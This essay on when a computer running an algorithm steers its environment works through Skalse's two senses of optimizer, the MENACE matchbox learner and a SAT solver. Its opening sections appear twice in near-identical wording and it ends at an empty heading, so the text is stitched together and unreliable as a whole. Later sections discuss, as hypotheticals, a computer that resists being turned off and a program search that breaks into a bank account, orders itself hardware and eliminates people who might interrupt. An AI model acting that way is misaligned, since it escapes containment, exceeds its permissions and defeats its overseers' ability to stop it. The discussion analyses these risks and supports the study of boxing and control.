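# When a Physical System Running an Algorithm Counts as an Optimizer of Its Environment

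## Two meanings of "optimizer"

In computer science, an optimizer is a program that finds the best solution, or one close to it, to a formally stated problem. In the theory of agents, and in much writing on AI safety, an optimizer is anything that reliably pushes the world around it towards certain states, like a person who keeps a room tidy. Both meanings can apply to a single computer, because its program is a mathematical procedure but the machine is a physical object that changes its surroundings whenever it runs. Researchers disagree about when such a machine steers its environment as well as computing an answer, partly because they disagree about what steering is.

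The computational meaning is easier to define. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) explains that an optimization problem has an objective function, which gives each candidate solution a score, and a feasible region, which is the set of candidates to search. The aim is to make the score as high or as low as possible. An optimization algorithm is a procedure that outputs the best candidate or an approximation to it.

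Suppose a carpenter makes tables and chairs. A table earns 30 dollars and takes two hours, a chair earns 20 dollars and takes one hour, and the carpenter has eight hours and enough wood for five pieces. Write x for the number of tables and y for the number of chairs. The objective function, which gives each plan its score, is 30x + 20y, and the feasible region contains every pair of non-negative numbers for which 2x + y ≤ 8 and x + y ≤ 5. This region is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 5). The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from corner to corner as long as the score rises. It can start at (0, 0) with a score of 0, go to (4, 0) with 120, and then to (3, 2) with 130. The next corner scores only 100, so the algorithm stops and outputs three tables and two chairs.

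The arithmetic is the same whether or not any furniture exists. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel write that the variable in such a problem can represent, for example, trades in a portfolio, the deflection of an aircraft's control surfaces, or the parameters of a statistical model. The algorithm finds the numbers that solve the problem, but the user states the problem and decides what the numbers represent.

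### Skalse's distinction

Joar Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, gave the two meanings separate labels. An optimizer_1 solves a computational optimization problem. Examples include a computer running a linear program solver, a SAT solver (which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula) or gradient descent (which improves a score by repeated small adjustments). An optimizer_2 optimizes its environment, meaning that it systematically pushes the environment in a certain direction, as humans do. Skalse introduced the labels because some arguments about AI, including one of Nick Bostrom's about software tools, seemed to him to switch from the first meaning to the second without explanation.

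Skalse holds that a system can be either kind of optimizer without being the other, and he gives an example of each.

The first is a linear program solver, which is software for problems like the carpenter's, where the objective function and all the constraints are linear. He imagines connecting one to a reinforcement learning environment, which is a setting, usually simulated, that takes in an action at each step and returns a new situation and a numerical reward. Suppose the environment is a maze, and the solver's two outputs control the wheels of a robot inside it. The solver outputs 3 and 2, and the robot goes wherever those values send it. If the price of a chair rises to 40 dollars, the outputs become 0 and 5 and the robot goes somewhere else, which is closer to the exit only by luck. The solver is an optimizer_1 because it solves the carpenter's problem correctly both times, but it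 is not an optimizer_2 because it doesn't steer the robot toward the exit.

Skalse allows an exception for hooking the solver up "in a particularly creative way", and some engineers do this professionally. Boyd and colleagues mention solvers that run in milliseconds aboard the Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy rockets, for landing. In such a controller, the variables stand for control actions, and the objective function and constraints describe the effects of those actions. The computation may be no more complex than the carpenter's. The difference is that people have put a description of the rocket's motion into the problem and connected the answer to the engines. Skalse's example therefore shows that solving is not enough for steering, which is all he needs to show, but it leaves open that a larger system containing a solver may steer very well.

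One commenter on Skalse's post suggested that the two kinds differ in whether they contain information about their environment. A typical solver contains none, but a very powerful SAT solver would look like an optimizer_2 if it were given a formula that encoded the dynamics of the world and asked for actions that achieve some goal. Another reader asked about a solver that finds such plans but never executes them, and the first commenter hesitantly classed it as an optimizer_1. Information about the world therefore seems insufficient unless the output also acts on the world.

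Skalse's example in the other direction is a simple tabular reinforcement learner. It learns by trial and error from rewards, and stores what it has learned in a table with separate entries for each situation. In the early 1960s, the British computer scientist Donald Michie built one without a computer. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes the machine, MENACE, which used matchboxes and coloured beads to learn noughts and crosses. It had 304 matchboxes, according to *Menace*, an article in the mathematics magazine *Chalkdust*. Each box stands for a position in the game, and each colour of bead for a possible move. A person finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays the move it stands for. After the game, the person adds beads of the colours drawn if MENACE won and takes beads away if it lost. Over many games, moves that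 tend to lead to wins become more likely, and MENACE's play improves.

In Skalse's account, a learner of this kind eventually pushes its environment in a particular direction, so it is an optimizer_2, but it runs no internal optimization algorithm, so it is not an optimizer_1. MENACE fits this description well. During a game, it selects each move by a bead drawn from a box, without comparing the available moves or looking ahead to their results.

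The claim is more debatable for other tabular learners. Many of them pick the action with the highest entry in the relevant row, which is a maximization over a few numbers. Mathematicians have also proved that the updating rules of some tabular learners approach the best possible behaviour, given enough experience. Someone who counts this as solving an optimization problem will call the learner an optimizer_1 as well. The example works best if optimizer_1 covers only systems that explicitly search among candidate solutions to a stated problem.

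The disagreement arises partly because the label optimizer_1 describes a mechanism, while optimizer_2 describes behaviour. A commenter on the post who preferred mechanistic definitions proposed keeping "optimizer" for optimizer_1 and using "agent" for an optimizer that searches over its own possible actions. By that definition, the rocket's landing controller is an agent and MENACE is not, although both push their surroundings in a definite direction.

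### Algorithms and matter

Michie later simulated the essentials of his matchbox machine with a program for a Pegasus 2 computer. The matchboxes and the computer had almost nothing physical in common, but both ran essentially the same learning procedure. An algorithm is abstract because it is defined by states and rules for moving between them, without reference to materials, but only a physical system can run it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses the term "problem of computational implementation" for the question of how a concrete physical system can perform a computation that a mathematical formalism defines in the abstract.

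Implementation is the relation between an algorithm and a physical system that runs it. Claiming that a system implements an algorithm requires an implementation map, a rule that matches physical states to the states of the algorithm they represent. The map is easy to give for MENACE: the number of green beads in a matchbox represents the weight of one move in one position, and the colour of the box's label is not part of the map.

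Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, give a general form of the condition that such a map has to meet. Let y be a state of the algorithm, and let φ(y) be the set of all physical states that stand for y, where the sets for different states of the algorithm do not overlap. Let g be the rule that takes the algorithm from its state at time t to its state at a later time t′, and let f be the physical evolution of the matter over the same interval. The matter emulates the algorithm if, for every y and every such pair of times,

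f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

In words: put the matter into any state that stands for y, let physics take its course, and it ends up in a state that stands for whatever the algorithm would have reached from y. Suppose a box holds four green beads and the rule after a win is to add three. The beads can lie in the box in countless ways, and every one of those arrangements belongs to φ(4). Whichever arrangement there was before, three more beads produce an arrangement that belongs to φ(7), as the rule requires. (The physical system has to include the person who drops the beads in. Matchboxes on a shelf compute nothing.)

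People in this debate often call an implementation map an isomorphism. Strictly, an isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, and the map for MENACE is many-to-one. It becomes one-to-one only if we group together all the arrangements with the same number of beads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such grouping as the common, though often implicit, way to match the uncountably many states in a physical description to the far fewer states of a computation.

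Because it lumps physical states together, an implementation map ignores most of what is physically going on, and the condition above constrains only what the map keeps. Two computers can therefore satisfy the condition for the same algorithm even if one runs silently and the other shakes the table. If we know that a machine implements the simplex algorithm, we know something exact about a few of its properties, but very little about how it affects its surroundings or whether it steers them.

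Running an algorithm always changes the computer's surroundings. Wolpert and Korbel point out that essentially all real computers that finish a calculation in finite time must operate far from thermodynamic equilibrium. Ordinary computers draw power and shed heat, so even solving the carpenter's problem warms the air slightly. Some readers have inferred from physical facts like these that every optimizer_1 is already an optimizer_2. A commenter on Skalse's post replied that changing the environment is not enough, because an optimizer_2 has to bring about a certain state of its environment systematically. I think most people would grant that this reply is right about warm air, but it depends heavily on what "systematically" means. Another commenter imagined a computer rigged so that starting the program always blows a fuse. Every run leads to the same state of the environment, yet few people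 would say that the program is steering the environment toward that state.

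## Two meanings of "optimizer"

In computer science, an optimizer is a program that finds the best solution, or something close to it, to a formally stated problem. In the theory of agents, and in much writing on AI safety, the word means anything that reliably pushes the world around it towards certain states, as a person does when keeping a room tidy. Both meanings can apply to a single computer, because its program is a mathematical procedure but the computer itself is a physical object that changes its surroundings whenever it runs. Researchers disagree about when such a machine steers its environment as well as computing an answer, partly because they disagree about what steering is.

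In the computational sense, an optimizer is an algorithm for solving optimization problems. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) divides such a problem into an objective function and a feasible region to search. The objective function scores each candidate solution, and the aim is to make that score as high or as low as possible. The feasible region is the set of allowed candidates. The algorithm outputs the best candidate in that set or an approximation to it.

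Suppose a carpenter makes tables and chairs. A table earns 30 dollars and takes two hours, a chair earns 20 dollars and takes one hour, and the carpenter has eight hours and enough wood for five pieces. If x is the number of tables and y is the number of chairs, the objective function is 30x + 20y, and the feasible region contains every pair of non-negative numbers for which 2x + y ≤ 8 and x + y ≤ 5. This region is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 5). The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from corner to corner as long as the value of the objective function rises. It can start at (0, 0), where the value is 0, then go to (4, 0), where it is 120, and then to (3, 2), where it is 130. The value at the next corner is only 100, so the algorithm stops and outputs x = 3 and y = 2, which means three tables and two chairs.

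The arithmetic is the same whether or not any furniture exists. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel say the variable in such a problem can represent, for example, trades in a portfolio, the deflection of an aircraft's control surfaces, or the parameters of a model. The algorithm finds the numbers, but the user states the problem and decides what the numbers mean.

### Skalse's distinction

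Joar Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) labels the two meanings separately. An optimizer_1 is a system that solves a computational optimization problem. His examples are computers running a linear program solver, a SAT solver (which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula) or gradient descent (which improves a score by repeated small adjustments). An optimizer_2 is a system that optimizes its environment, meaning it systematically pushes the environment in a certain direction. His first example is humans. Skalse introduced the labels because he thought some arguments about AI, including one of Nick Bostrom's about software tools, switched from the first meaning to the second without explanation.

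Skalse holds that a system can be either kind of optimizer without being the other, and he gives an example of each.

One is a linear program solver, which is software for problems like the carpenter's, where the objective function and all the constraints are linear. He imagines connecting it to a reinforcement learning environment, which is a setting, usually simulated, that takes in an action at each step and returns a new situation and a numerical reward. Suppose the setting is a maze, and someone connects the solver's two outputs to the wheels of a robot inside it. The solver outputs 3 and 2, and the robot moves accordingly. If a chair comes to earn 40 dollars, the outputs become 0 and 5 and the robot goes somewhere else, no nearer to the exit except by luck. The solver is an optimizer_1 because it solves the carpenter's problem correctly both times, but it is not an optimizer_2 because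 it doesn't steer the robot toward the exit.

Skalse allows an exception for hooking the solver up "in a particularly creative way", and some engineers do this professionally. Boyd and colleagues mention solvers that run in milliseconds aboard the Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy rockets, for landing. In such a controller, the variables represent control actions, and the objective function and constraints describe the effects of those actions. The controller can steer the rocket because people have put a description of the rocket's motion into the problem and connected the answer to the engines. Skalse's example therefore shows that solving is not enough for steering, which is all he needs to show, but a larger system with a solver inside it may still steer very well.

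One commenter on Skalse's post suggested that the two kinds differ in what they know about their environment. A typical solver contains no information about its environment, but a very powerful SAT solver would look like an optimizer_2 if someone gave it a formula encoding the dynamics of the world and asked it for actions that achieve some goal. Another reader asked about a solver that finds such plans but never executes them, and the first commenter hesitantly classified it as an optimizer_1. Information about the world therefore seems insufficient unless the output also acts on the world.

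Skalse's example in the other direction is a simple tabular reinforcement learner, a system that learns from rewards by trial and error and stores what it has learned in a table with separate entries for each situation. Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, built one without a computer in the early 1960s. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, describes the device, MENACE, which uses matchboxes and coloured beads to learn noughts and crosses. It had 304 matchboxes, according to *Menace*, an article in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust. Each box stands for a position in the game, and each bead colour for a possible move. A person finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays the corresponding move. After the game, the person adds beads of the colours drawn if MENACE won and removes beads if it lost. Moves that tend to lead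 to wins become more likely, so MENACE's play improves over many games.

In Skalse's account, a learner of this kind eventually pushes its environment in a particular direction, so it is an optimizer_2, but it is not an optimizer_1 because it runs no internal optimization algorithm. MENACE fits this description well. It picks each move by drawing a bead from a box, without comparing the available moves or looking ahead to their results.

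For other tabular learners the claim is more debatable. Many of them pick the action with the highest entry in the relevant row of the table, which is a maximization over a few numbers. Mathematicians have also proved that the update rules of some tabular learners converge to the best possible behaviour, given enough experience of the right kind. Someone who counts this convergence as solving an optimization problem will also want to call the learner an optimizer_1. The example works best if optimizer_1 covers only systems that explicitly search among candidate solutions to a stated problem.

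Part of the problem is that optimizer_1 is defined by its mechanism and optimizer_2 by its behaviour. A commenter who preferred mechanistic definitions proposed keeping "optimizer" for optimizer_1 and using "agent" for an optimizer that searches over its own possible actions. By that definition, the rocket's landing controller is an agent and MENACE is not, although both push their surroundings in a definite direction.

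### Algorithms and matter

Michie later simulated the essentials of his matchbox machine with a program for a Pegasus 2 computer. The matchboxes and the computer had almost nothing physical in common, but they ran essentially the same learning procedure. An algorithm is abstract. It is defined by states and rules for moving between them, without reference to any material, and it runs only when a physical system carries it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes the problem of computational implementation, which is to explain how a concrete physical system can perform a computation defined by an abstract mathematical formalism.

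Implementation is the relation between an algorithm and a physical system that runs it. To claim that a system implements an algorithm, one needs an implementation map, a rule that matches physical states to the states of the algorithm they stand for. The map is easy to give for MENACE. The number of green beads in a box stands for the weight of one move in one position, and the picture on the matchbox doesn't stand for anything in the algorithm.

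Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, give a general form of the condition that such a map has to meet. Let y be a state of the algorithm, and let φ(y) be the set of all physical states that stand for y, where the sets for different states of the algorithm do not overlap. Let g be the rule that takes the algorithm from its state at time t to its state at a later time t′, and let f be the physical evolution of the matter over the same interval. The matter emulates the algorithm if, for every y and every such pair of times,

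f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

In words: put the matter into any state that stands for y, let physics take its course, and it ends up in a state that stands for whatever the algorithm would have reached from y. Suppose a box holds four green beads and the rule after a win is to add three. The beads can lie in the box in countless ways, and every one of those arrangements belongs to φ(4). Whichever arrangement there was before, three more beads produce an arrangement that belongs to φ(7), as the rule requires. (The physical system has to include the person who drops the beads in. Matchboxes on a shelf do not update themselves.)

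People in this debate often call an implementation map an isomorphism. Strictly, an isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, but the map for MENACE is many-to-one. It becomes one-to-one only if we group all the arrangements with the same number of beads. Some grouping or selection like this is nearly always necessary because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, ordinary physical descriptions give a system uncountably many states and ordinary computational descriptions give it far fewer.

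This lumping matters for the question of steering because an implementation map ignores most of what is physically going on, and the condition above constrains only the part the map keeps. Two computers can satisfy the condition for the same algorithm while one runs silently and the other shakes the table. Someone who knows that a machine implements the simplex algorithm therefore knows a few of its properties exactly, but very little about how it affects the room.

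Running an algorithm always affects the computer's surroundings. Wolpert and Korbel note that essentially all real computers that finish a calculation in finite time must operate far from thermodynamic equilibrium. An ordinary computer draws power and sheds heat, so even solving the carpenter's problem warms the air slightly. Some readers of Skalse's post argued that every optimizer_1 is therefore already an optimizer_2. Another commenter replied that changing the environment is not enough, because an optimizer_2 has to bring about a certain state of its environment systematically. This rules out the warm air, but "systematically" needs a more precise definition. Another commenter imagined a computer rigged so that starting the program causes a power surge and blows a fuse. If this happens on every run, the program produces the same state every time, yet few people would say that it steers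 the fuse.

### Three questions to keep apart

A system's environment is everything outside its boundary, and somebody has to choose that boundary. For MENACE, it could enclose only the matchboxes, which makes the person who draws the beads part of the environment, or it could enclose the boxes and the person, which leaves only the board and the opponent outside. Reinforcement learning researchers usually count a robot's own motors as part of its environment. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents admit many plausible boundaries, and that the choice can change important quantities, such as which policy is optimal. One reader asked Skalse what should count as the environment of a SAT solver.

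The claim that a computer "is an optimizer" can conflate three questions: whether this matter runs this algorithm, whether it steers anything, and whether the thing it steers lies outside it. An implementation map settles only the first. The carpenter's solver shows that the other two can have different answers. Wherever the simplex algorithm starts among the corners of the region, the computer's memory ends up holding 3 and 2, so in a thin sense the machine steers its own memory. That memory is inside the system if we draw the boundary around the whole computer. If we draw it around the processor instead, the memory chips become part of the environment, and the machine seems to have become an optimizer_2 even though its transistors behave exactly as before.

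There is no universally accepted definition of steering, according to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are). The page adds that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". Another page of the wiki, *Optimization*, briefly describes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states, and reports that researchers differ over both the formal definition and the intuitive idea. The wiki also uses "optimizer" in a further sense, to mean the particular region of a system, if there is one, that is responsible for the system's optimization. Alex Altair warns in *About this wiki* that these statements are the group's opinion, since very few claims in the field would be accepted by most researchers without changes.

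The group distinguishes between defining optimization and detecting it, which are easy to confuse. A definition should settle whether a given system is optimizing, but it may not give anyone a practical way to find out, which would then require a separate, perhaps approximate, method. A good definition also has to deal with trivial targets. Otherwise, one can always say afterwards that a system was optimizing for exactly what it ended up doing, and the robot that wandered off to a corner of the maze on the instructions 3 and 2 would count as having steered for that corner.

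## A SAT solver running on an ordinary computer

Satisfiability, or SAT for short, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

The three parts in brackets are the formula's clauses, and the formula is true only if every clause is true. A SAT solver searches for an assignment, meaning a value for each variable, that makes the formula true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the assignment 010 makes a false, b true and c false.

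The simplest solver is a brute-force search. It counts up from 000 in binary, checks the clauses at each number, and stops at the first assignment that satisfies all of them:

| Assignment (abc) | a or b | not a or c | not b or not c | True clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | false | true | true | 2 |
| 001 | false | true | true | 2 |
| 010 | true | true | true | 3 |

The search stops at the third of the eight possible assignments and outputs 010. The program never reaches 101, the only other assignment that works. Brute force is too slow for large formulas because n variables have 2ⁿ assignments. At a billion checks per second, 50 variables could take 13 days and 100 variables could take about 40 trillion years. Practical solvers skip most of this work, but the brute-force version is easier to trace down to the hardware.

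A reader of *Two senses of “optimizer”* doubted that a SAT solver is an optimizer, since it has no obvious quantity to maximize or minimize. Skalse replied that many SAT solvers do work as optimizers, for example by trying to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The last column of the table shows the objective function for that case. Another commenter thought that a solver which only tried random assignments until one worked would not qualify unless it also kept the best assignment so far. The counting search keeps no such record, so it might not qualify either. But it does solve the problem by going through candidates and scoring them, and participants in the thread used brute-force search as an example of an optimizer_1.

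The computer stores each variable as a bit in a small circuit whose voltage is high for 1 and low for 0. The step from 000 to 001 changes one of these voltages, and the step from 001 to 010 changes two. Other circuits switch as the processor evaluates the clauses and determines whether to continue. Whenever a circuit switches, a little charge moves, and the energy that moved it becomes heat. The changing currents also produce a weak electromagnetic field around the machine. At the end of the search, the bits hold 010, the processor is very slightly warmer, and the computer has drawn some electricity from the wall outlet.

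The implementation map covers only the voltages, and only coarsely, since any voltage above a certain threshold counts as a 1. Heat, stray fields and fan noise have no counterpart in the algorithm.

### The argument that every solver is an optimizer_2

One commenter on Skalse's post argued that these physical facts undermine the distinction between the two kinds of optimizer. The commenter called the distinction Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the material world. On this view, an optimizer_1 seems confined to mathematics only because people forget the machine it runs on. It can turn into an optimizer_2 through unintended side effects or as its scope gradually widens. The commenter added that it was an optimizer_2 all along, and that only its guardrails kept it to a small part of the world.

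Skalse asked for a more precise statement, and the objector answered with a SAT solver. The argument runs as follows:

1. On paper, the solver is an algorithm A that operates on some variables V and some logical conditions P.
2. A computer C never runs A itself. It contains physical counterparts C(V), C(P) and C(A), and only these do anything.
3. C(A) is matter, and it doesn't "know" that it is an algorithm. It is therefore an optimizer_1 only to the extent that an isomorphism holds between what it does and A.
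4. C(A) produces a solution by rearranging the matter it is in contact with.
5. That matter is its environment, so C(A) optimizes its environment and is an optimizer_2.
6. Keeping C(A) within the isomorphism is an engineering task, namely making an optimizer_2 behave as if it were an optimizer_1. It doesn't change what kind of thing C(A) is.

In the example, A is the rule "count up, check, stop", C(V) is the three small circuits, and C(A) is the rest of the machinery that changes their voltages. The objector's practical concern was boxing, AI safety researchers' term for isolating an AI system from the outside world. A program may be harmless as a piece of mathematics, but the machine running it could still do something dangerous that nobody wrote into the program.

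The objector is right that people have to look beyond the algorithm to find out what a machine will do. But the claim that A never runs is partly a choice of words. People ordinarily say that a computer runs an algorithm when it contains a suitable physical counterpart of that algorithm. Philosophers disagree about which counterparts are suitable, but few would object to the one in a desktop computer. Skalse's own examples of optimizer_1 were computers running solvers, so his label already applied to physical systems like C(A). He also told the objector that the distinction doesn't seem to disappear if we think of a computer as a physical structure embedded in the world.

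The engineering task also involves more than "keeping within the isomorphism". A stray particle of radiation might flip a bit in the SAT computer, so that 010 becomes 110 and the machine outputs a wrong answer. This breaks the correspondence with A. The machine might also output 010 correctly while its electromagnetic field disturbs a radio in the next room. In that case the correspondence with A is still perfect, because the map never included the field. The objector had both kinds of failure in mind, but making the isomorphism hold without exception would prevent only the wrong answers.

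### Side effects and steering

Nobody in the thread denied that a running solver changes its surroundings. Skalse granted that the distinction can be "leaky" and thought people should examine how leaky it is in each case. The objector answered that there is always some leak, which is correct if any physical effect outside the algorithm counts as one. The weak point of the objector's argument is that it infers "C(A) optimizes the matter around it" from "C(A) rearranges the matter around it".

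This move is as defensible for the three bits that hold the variables as it was for the memory of the carpenter's solver, provided that the boundary leaves the bits outside the system. Suppose the counter goes back to 000 after 111. Then whichever of the eight values it starts from, it will end at 010 or 101, the only assignments that satisfy the formula. But this only redescribes solving the formula in physical terms. Any working solver has to put some matter into a state that represents the answer, or nobody could read it.

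The computer warms the air in the room, but the program doesn't select assignments by how much they warm it. If someone opens a window in winter, a thermostat turns up the heating, but the solver goes through the same assignments in the same order, and the computer gives off about as much heat as before. Whether the solver stops depends on the three bits and the formula, not on the room's temperature. Skalse makes the general point that running an optimization algorithm internally does not imply selecting outputs so that they optimize the environment.

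As a working distinction, a side effect is a change that a system causes but that doesn't affect what the system selects. A system steers part of the world when it selects its actions according to their effects on that part, or when an earlier process selected the system according to those effects. The second condition covers cases like MENACE, the matchbox machine, whose supply of beads was shaped by wins and losses in earlier games.

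The objector's argument therefore supports a conclusion about the bits but not about the room. This gap is serious because a solver steering its own counter to 010 is harmless.

A computer can reliably cause a side effect without steering towards it. A laptop running a SAT solver on a very long formula with no charger will drain its battery whatever the formula is and wherever the search starts. *a new definition of optimizer* raises the same difficulty for definitions based on a target towards which a system robustly evolves. An unattended toaster fits such a definition because the bread ends up toasted or burnt however someone rearranges it. So does a rocket set to burn all its fuel, since it ends up with an empty tank wherever it starts. A definition that counts these as optimizers will also count the laptop as optimizing for a flat battery.

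The commenter who imagined a program that always blows a fuse also thought it was hard to define "environment" without being arbitrary, and easier to talk about everything an optimizer affects. But what a program affects depends on the hardware it runs on and whatever happens to be near the machine. The proposal would also make the objector's argument too easy, because every machine would affect its environment by definition. Whether the machine steers its environment would still be an open question.

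Another commenter thought that a solver counts as an optimizer_2 only if it gets its feedback from the real world. For example, a program might receive a map of cities and improve a salesman's route by making small changes and keeping each one that shortens the trip. Its feedback is the length of the route, which the computer calculates from stored data. The objector replied that all feedback is about the real world, because computation can only happen there. The commenter answered that feedback from inside the computer rewards only states inside the computer, so only the computer gets optimized.

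The objector's reply repeats the earlier mistake. The stored length is physical, but what matters is which other physical quantities can change it. Moving a real city would not change the length in memory, and neither would heating the room, unless the heat caused an error. The proposal still needs care because "inside the computer" covers a lot of hardware. The same commenter noted that a program's correct answers might be stored outside the area its designers meant it to use, and that the program might try to reach them.

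### Skalse's two computers

Skalse had anticipated an objection of this kind in a note at the end of his post. The objection is that there is no sharp boundary between the inside and the outside of a computer, so an optimizer_1 is just an optimizer whose target is a state of its own computer, while the target of an optimizer_2 lies outside. He answered by comparing a computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to prevent people from turning it off while it does so.

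According to Skalse, only the system that resists being turned off is an optimizer_2, and it optimizes the state of the computer it is installed on. Both systems can end with the same answer in memory, so the location of the target can't distinguish them. He adds that power isn't the difference either, because the plain solver might be better at linear programs.

The example also applies to SAT. If someone pulls the plug after the search has checked 001, the brute-force solver loses its place and never outputs 010. Nothing in the program detects that someone is pulling the plug or responds to it. If the machine were optimizing the state of its memory the way a person optimizes a room, we would expect it to respond to threats to that state.

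Skalse's pair shows a real difference between two extreme cases, but it doesn't settle where to draw the line between them. Many programs save their progress to disk so they can continue after a power cut, and some computers have memory that detects and repairs flipped bits. A machine with both of these protections against interference is a little closer to Skalse's second computer than a machine with neither, although it doesn't resist anybody.

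An ordinary computer also contains at least one part that steers something physical. Many computers measure the processor's temperature and speed up the fan when the processor gets too hot, which keeps the temperature within a range despite changes in the workload and the weather, as a thermostat would. So the whole machine is both an optimizer_1 and, in a modest way, an optimizer_2. But the fan controller does the steering, and would do the same if the computer were playing a film instead of running the solver. The computer can therefore be an optimizer_2 whether or not the solver is one.

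### A box that does nothing else of interest

Another reply in the thread, apparently by the commenter Skalse calls ofer, defended the distinction as useful shorthand for describing a certain kind of box. The quarks in the box do nothing interesting except implement a Turing machine, which is an abstract model of a computer. The Turing machine performs well on a formal optimization problem and "does not do any other interesting stuff".

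The description makes separate claims about the algorithm and the physical computer running it. Reading the SAT solver's source code might establish that the algorithm only counts, checks and stops. Establishing that the computer does nothing else would require examining the machine, because the code doesn't describe the power supply. The objector's best point was that people tend to check the code and assume they know what examining the machine would show. The shorthand separates the two claims, and Skalse gave clearer thinking about such cases as one of his reasons for drawing the distinction.

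The commenter then argued that a box might contain an arbitrarily strong optimizer_1 and no optimizer_2, as when an arbitrarily large computer runs a brute-force search on a formal problem. The objector said that this was impossible because every optimizer_1 is an optimizer_2. But the brute-force search supports the commenter. A larger machine could handle 100 variables instead of three, and the program would still only count up, check the clauses and stop. It could solve far larger formulas without becoming any more able to respond to anything in the room.

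Its side effects would grow, however, because a computer large enough to get through 2¹⁰⁰ assignments in a reasonable time would use a vast amount of power, and its heat could do great damage. The commenter explicitly said that the description of the box does not imply that it is safe. Harm and steering are separate matters, and an engineer protecting a building from an overheating computer doesn't need to decide whether the computer is an optimizer_2.

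Even brute-force search may not stay confined to its formal problem if scoring a candidate means running it. Ordinary SAT formulas don't raise this difficulty, since checking 010 against three clauses is harmless. But if the candidates are programs, the search has to execute some of them to find out how good they are, and one of them might be an optimizer_2. The commenter later added this qualification to the example.

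### How a side effect could become steering

Under the working distinction between side effects and steering, a solver could go from one to the other. Suppose a programmer adds a routine that tries different orders for the assignments and keeps whichever order finishes soonest by the clock. Many processors slow down when they get hot, so an order that produces less heat may finish sooner. Counting from 000 to 111 in ordinary binary takes 11 bit flips. The order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100 covers the same assignments in 7, because each step changes a single bit. In practice, the heat saved would be tiny compared with the heat from everything else the processor does. But in principle, the program has started, very slightly, to steer the temperature of its processor, because heat now influences which order the routine keeps.

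A commenter described a more dramatic version. A powerful optimizer might search through possible programs and run the one it predicts will find the answer quickest. That could be a program that sends currents through the computer to emit radio waves, reaches a nearby wireless router, breaks into a bank account, and orders better hardware for itself. The commenter thought Bostrom meant this sort of case in the passage that Skalse criticizes, where software plans its own search for a solution and the plan begins with acquiring more computing resources and eliminating people who might interrupt.

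The example describes a possible route from optimizer_1 to optimizer_2, but it requires a search over programs, a measure of speed that depends on real events, and some way to predict that radio waves will lead to new hardware, all of which the SAT solver lacks. Skalse replied that an AI may contain an optimization algorithm that has no access to the AI's model of the world. The commenter answered that the inner program could use its hardware as a kind of sense organ and build its own model. Both agreed that much depends on the design. As a remedy, the commenter suggested replacing the clock with a fixed formula that estimates speed, as computer scientists do when they count an algorithm's steps. Heat would then not affect how either order of the eight assignments is rated.

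The objector's other suggestion, that the solver's scope could widen gradually, also needs a mechanism, because the brute-force solver's code stays the same however many formulas it solves. Another commenter thought that an optimizer_1 will not generally rewrite itself into an optimizer_2, but that a training procedure such as gradient descent can make the change, so that a system is an optimizer_1 early in training and an optimizer_2 later. Skalse agreed. This is a reason to watch systems that are repeatedly modified according to their performance, but not to think that a fixed program was an optimizer_2 from the start.

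### Knowing about the environment and caring about it

The thread contains two proposals for what an optimizer_2 has that a SAT solver lacks. The first is knowledge of the environment. Someone replied that the difference might instead be whether the optimizer cares about the environment. They suspected that the two proposals are in some sense equivalent, but were not fully satisfied with either.

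We can compare them using the formula from the beginning of the section. Let a mean that a window is open, b that a heater is on, and c that a fan is on. The clauses then form three rules for a room: the window is open or the heater is on; if the window is open, the fan is on; and the heater and fan are never on together. The assignment 010 is a plan for heating the room, and 101 is a plan for airing it.

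The solver now contains a little information about the room, at least to the person who chose the meanings, but every voltage during its run is the same as before. It outputs the heating plan because it counts upwards, and it would output the airing plan if it counted down from 111. If the user connected the output to motors and switches, the machine would reliably bring the window, the heater and the fan into a state that obeys the rules, so in that limited respect it would steer the room. But it would turn on the heater even on the hottest day of the year, because its selection doesn't depend on the temperature.

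So a system can have information about its surroundings, and even control over them, without steering every feature its actions affect. Steering doesn't seem to require knowledge either. One commenter pointed out that an algorithm may stumble on an effective strategy for dealing with its environment without having a good model of it. In MENACE, for example, the beads record which moves have tended to win but don't describe the opponent or the rules of the game.

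"Caring" is a riskier word because it suggests feelings, which nobody in the debate attributed to a SAT solver. But it can be defined more plainly. A system cares about a feature of the world if differences in that feature affect which actions it selects, or which actions a learning process reinforces. By this definition, a thermostat cares about the temperature of a room, although it knows almost nothing. A detailed weather simulation doesn't care about the weather, although it contains a lot of information about it. The wired-up SAT solver cares about whether the three rules hold, but not about the temperature.

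The two proposals are nearly equivalent for a system that plans. To choose actions by their expected effects, it needs some information about which actions have which effects, so it can't care in this sense without knowing something. The person who proposed caring may have had this equivalence in mind. It doesn't hold for systems that learn by trial and error or react by a fixed rule, and for those systems caring is the better guide to what Skalse means by an optimizer_2.

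An optimizer_2 has to succeed as well as care. A thermostat with a broken heater still switches on when the room gets cold, and its selection depends on the temperature exactly as before, but it no longer warms the room.

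## A rock said to run a program

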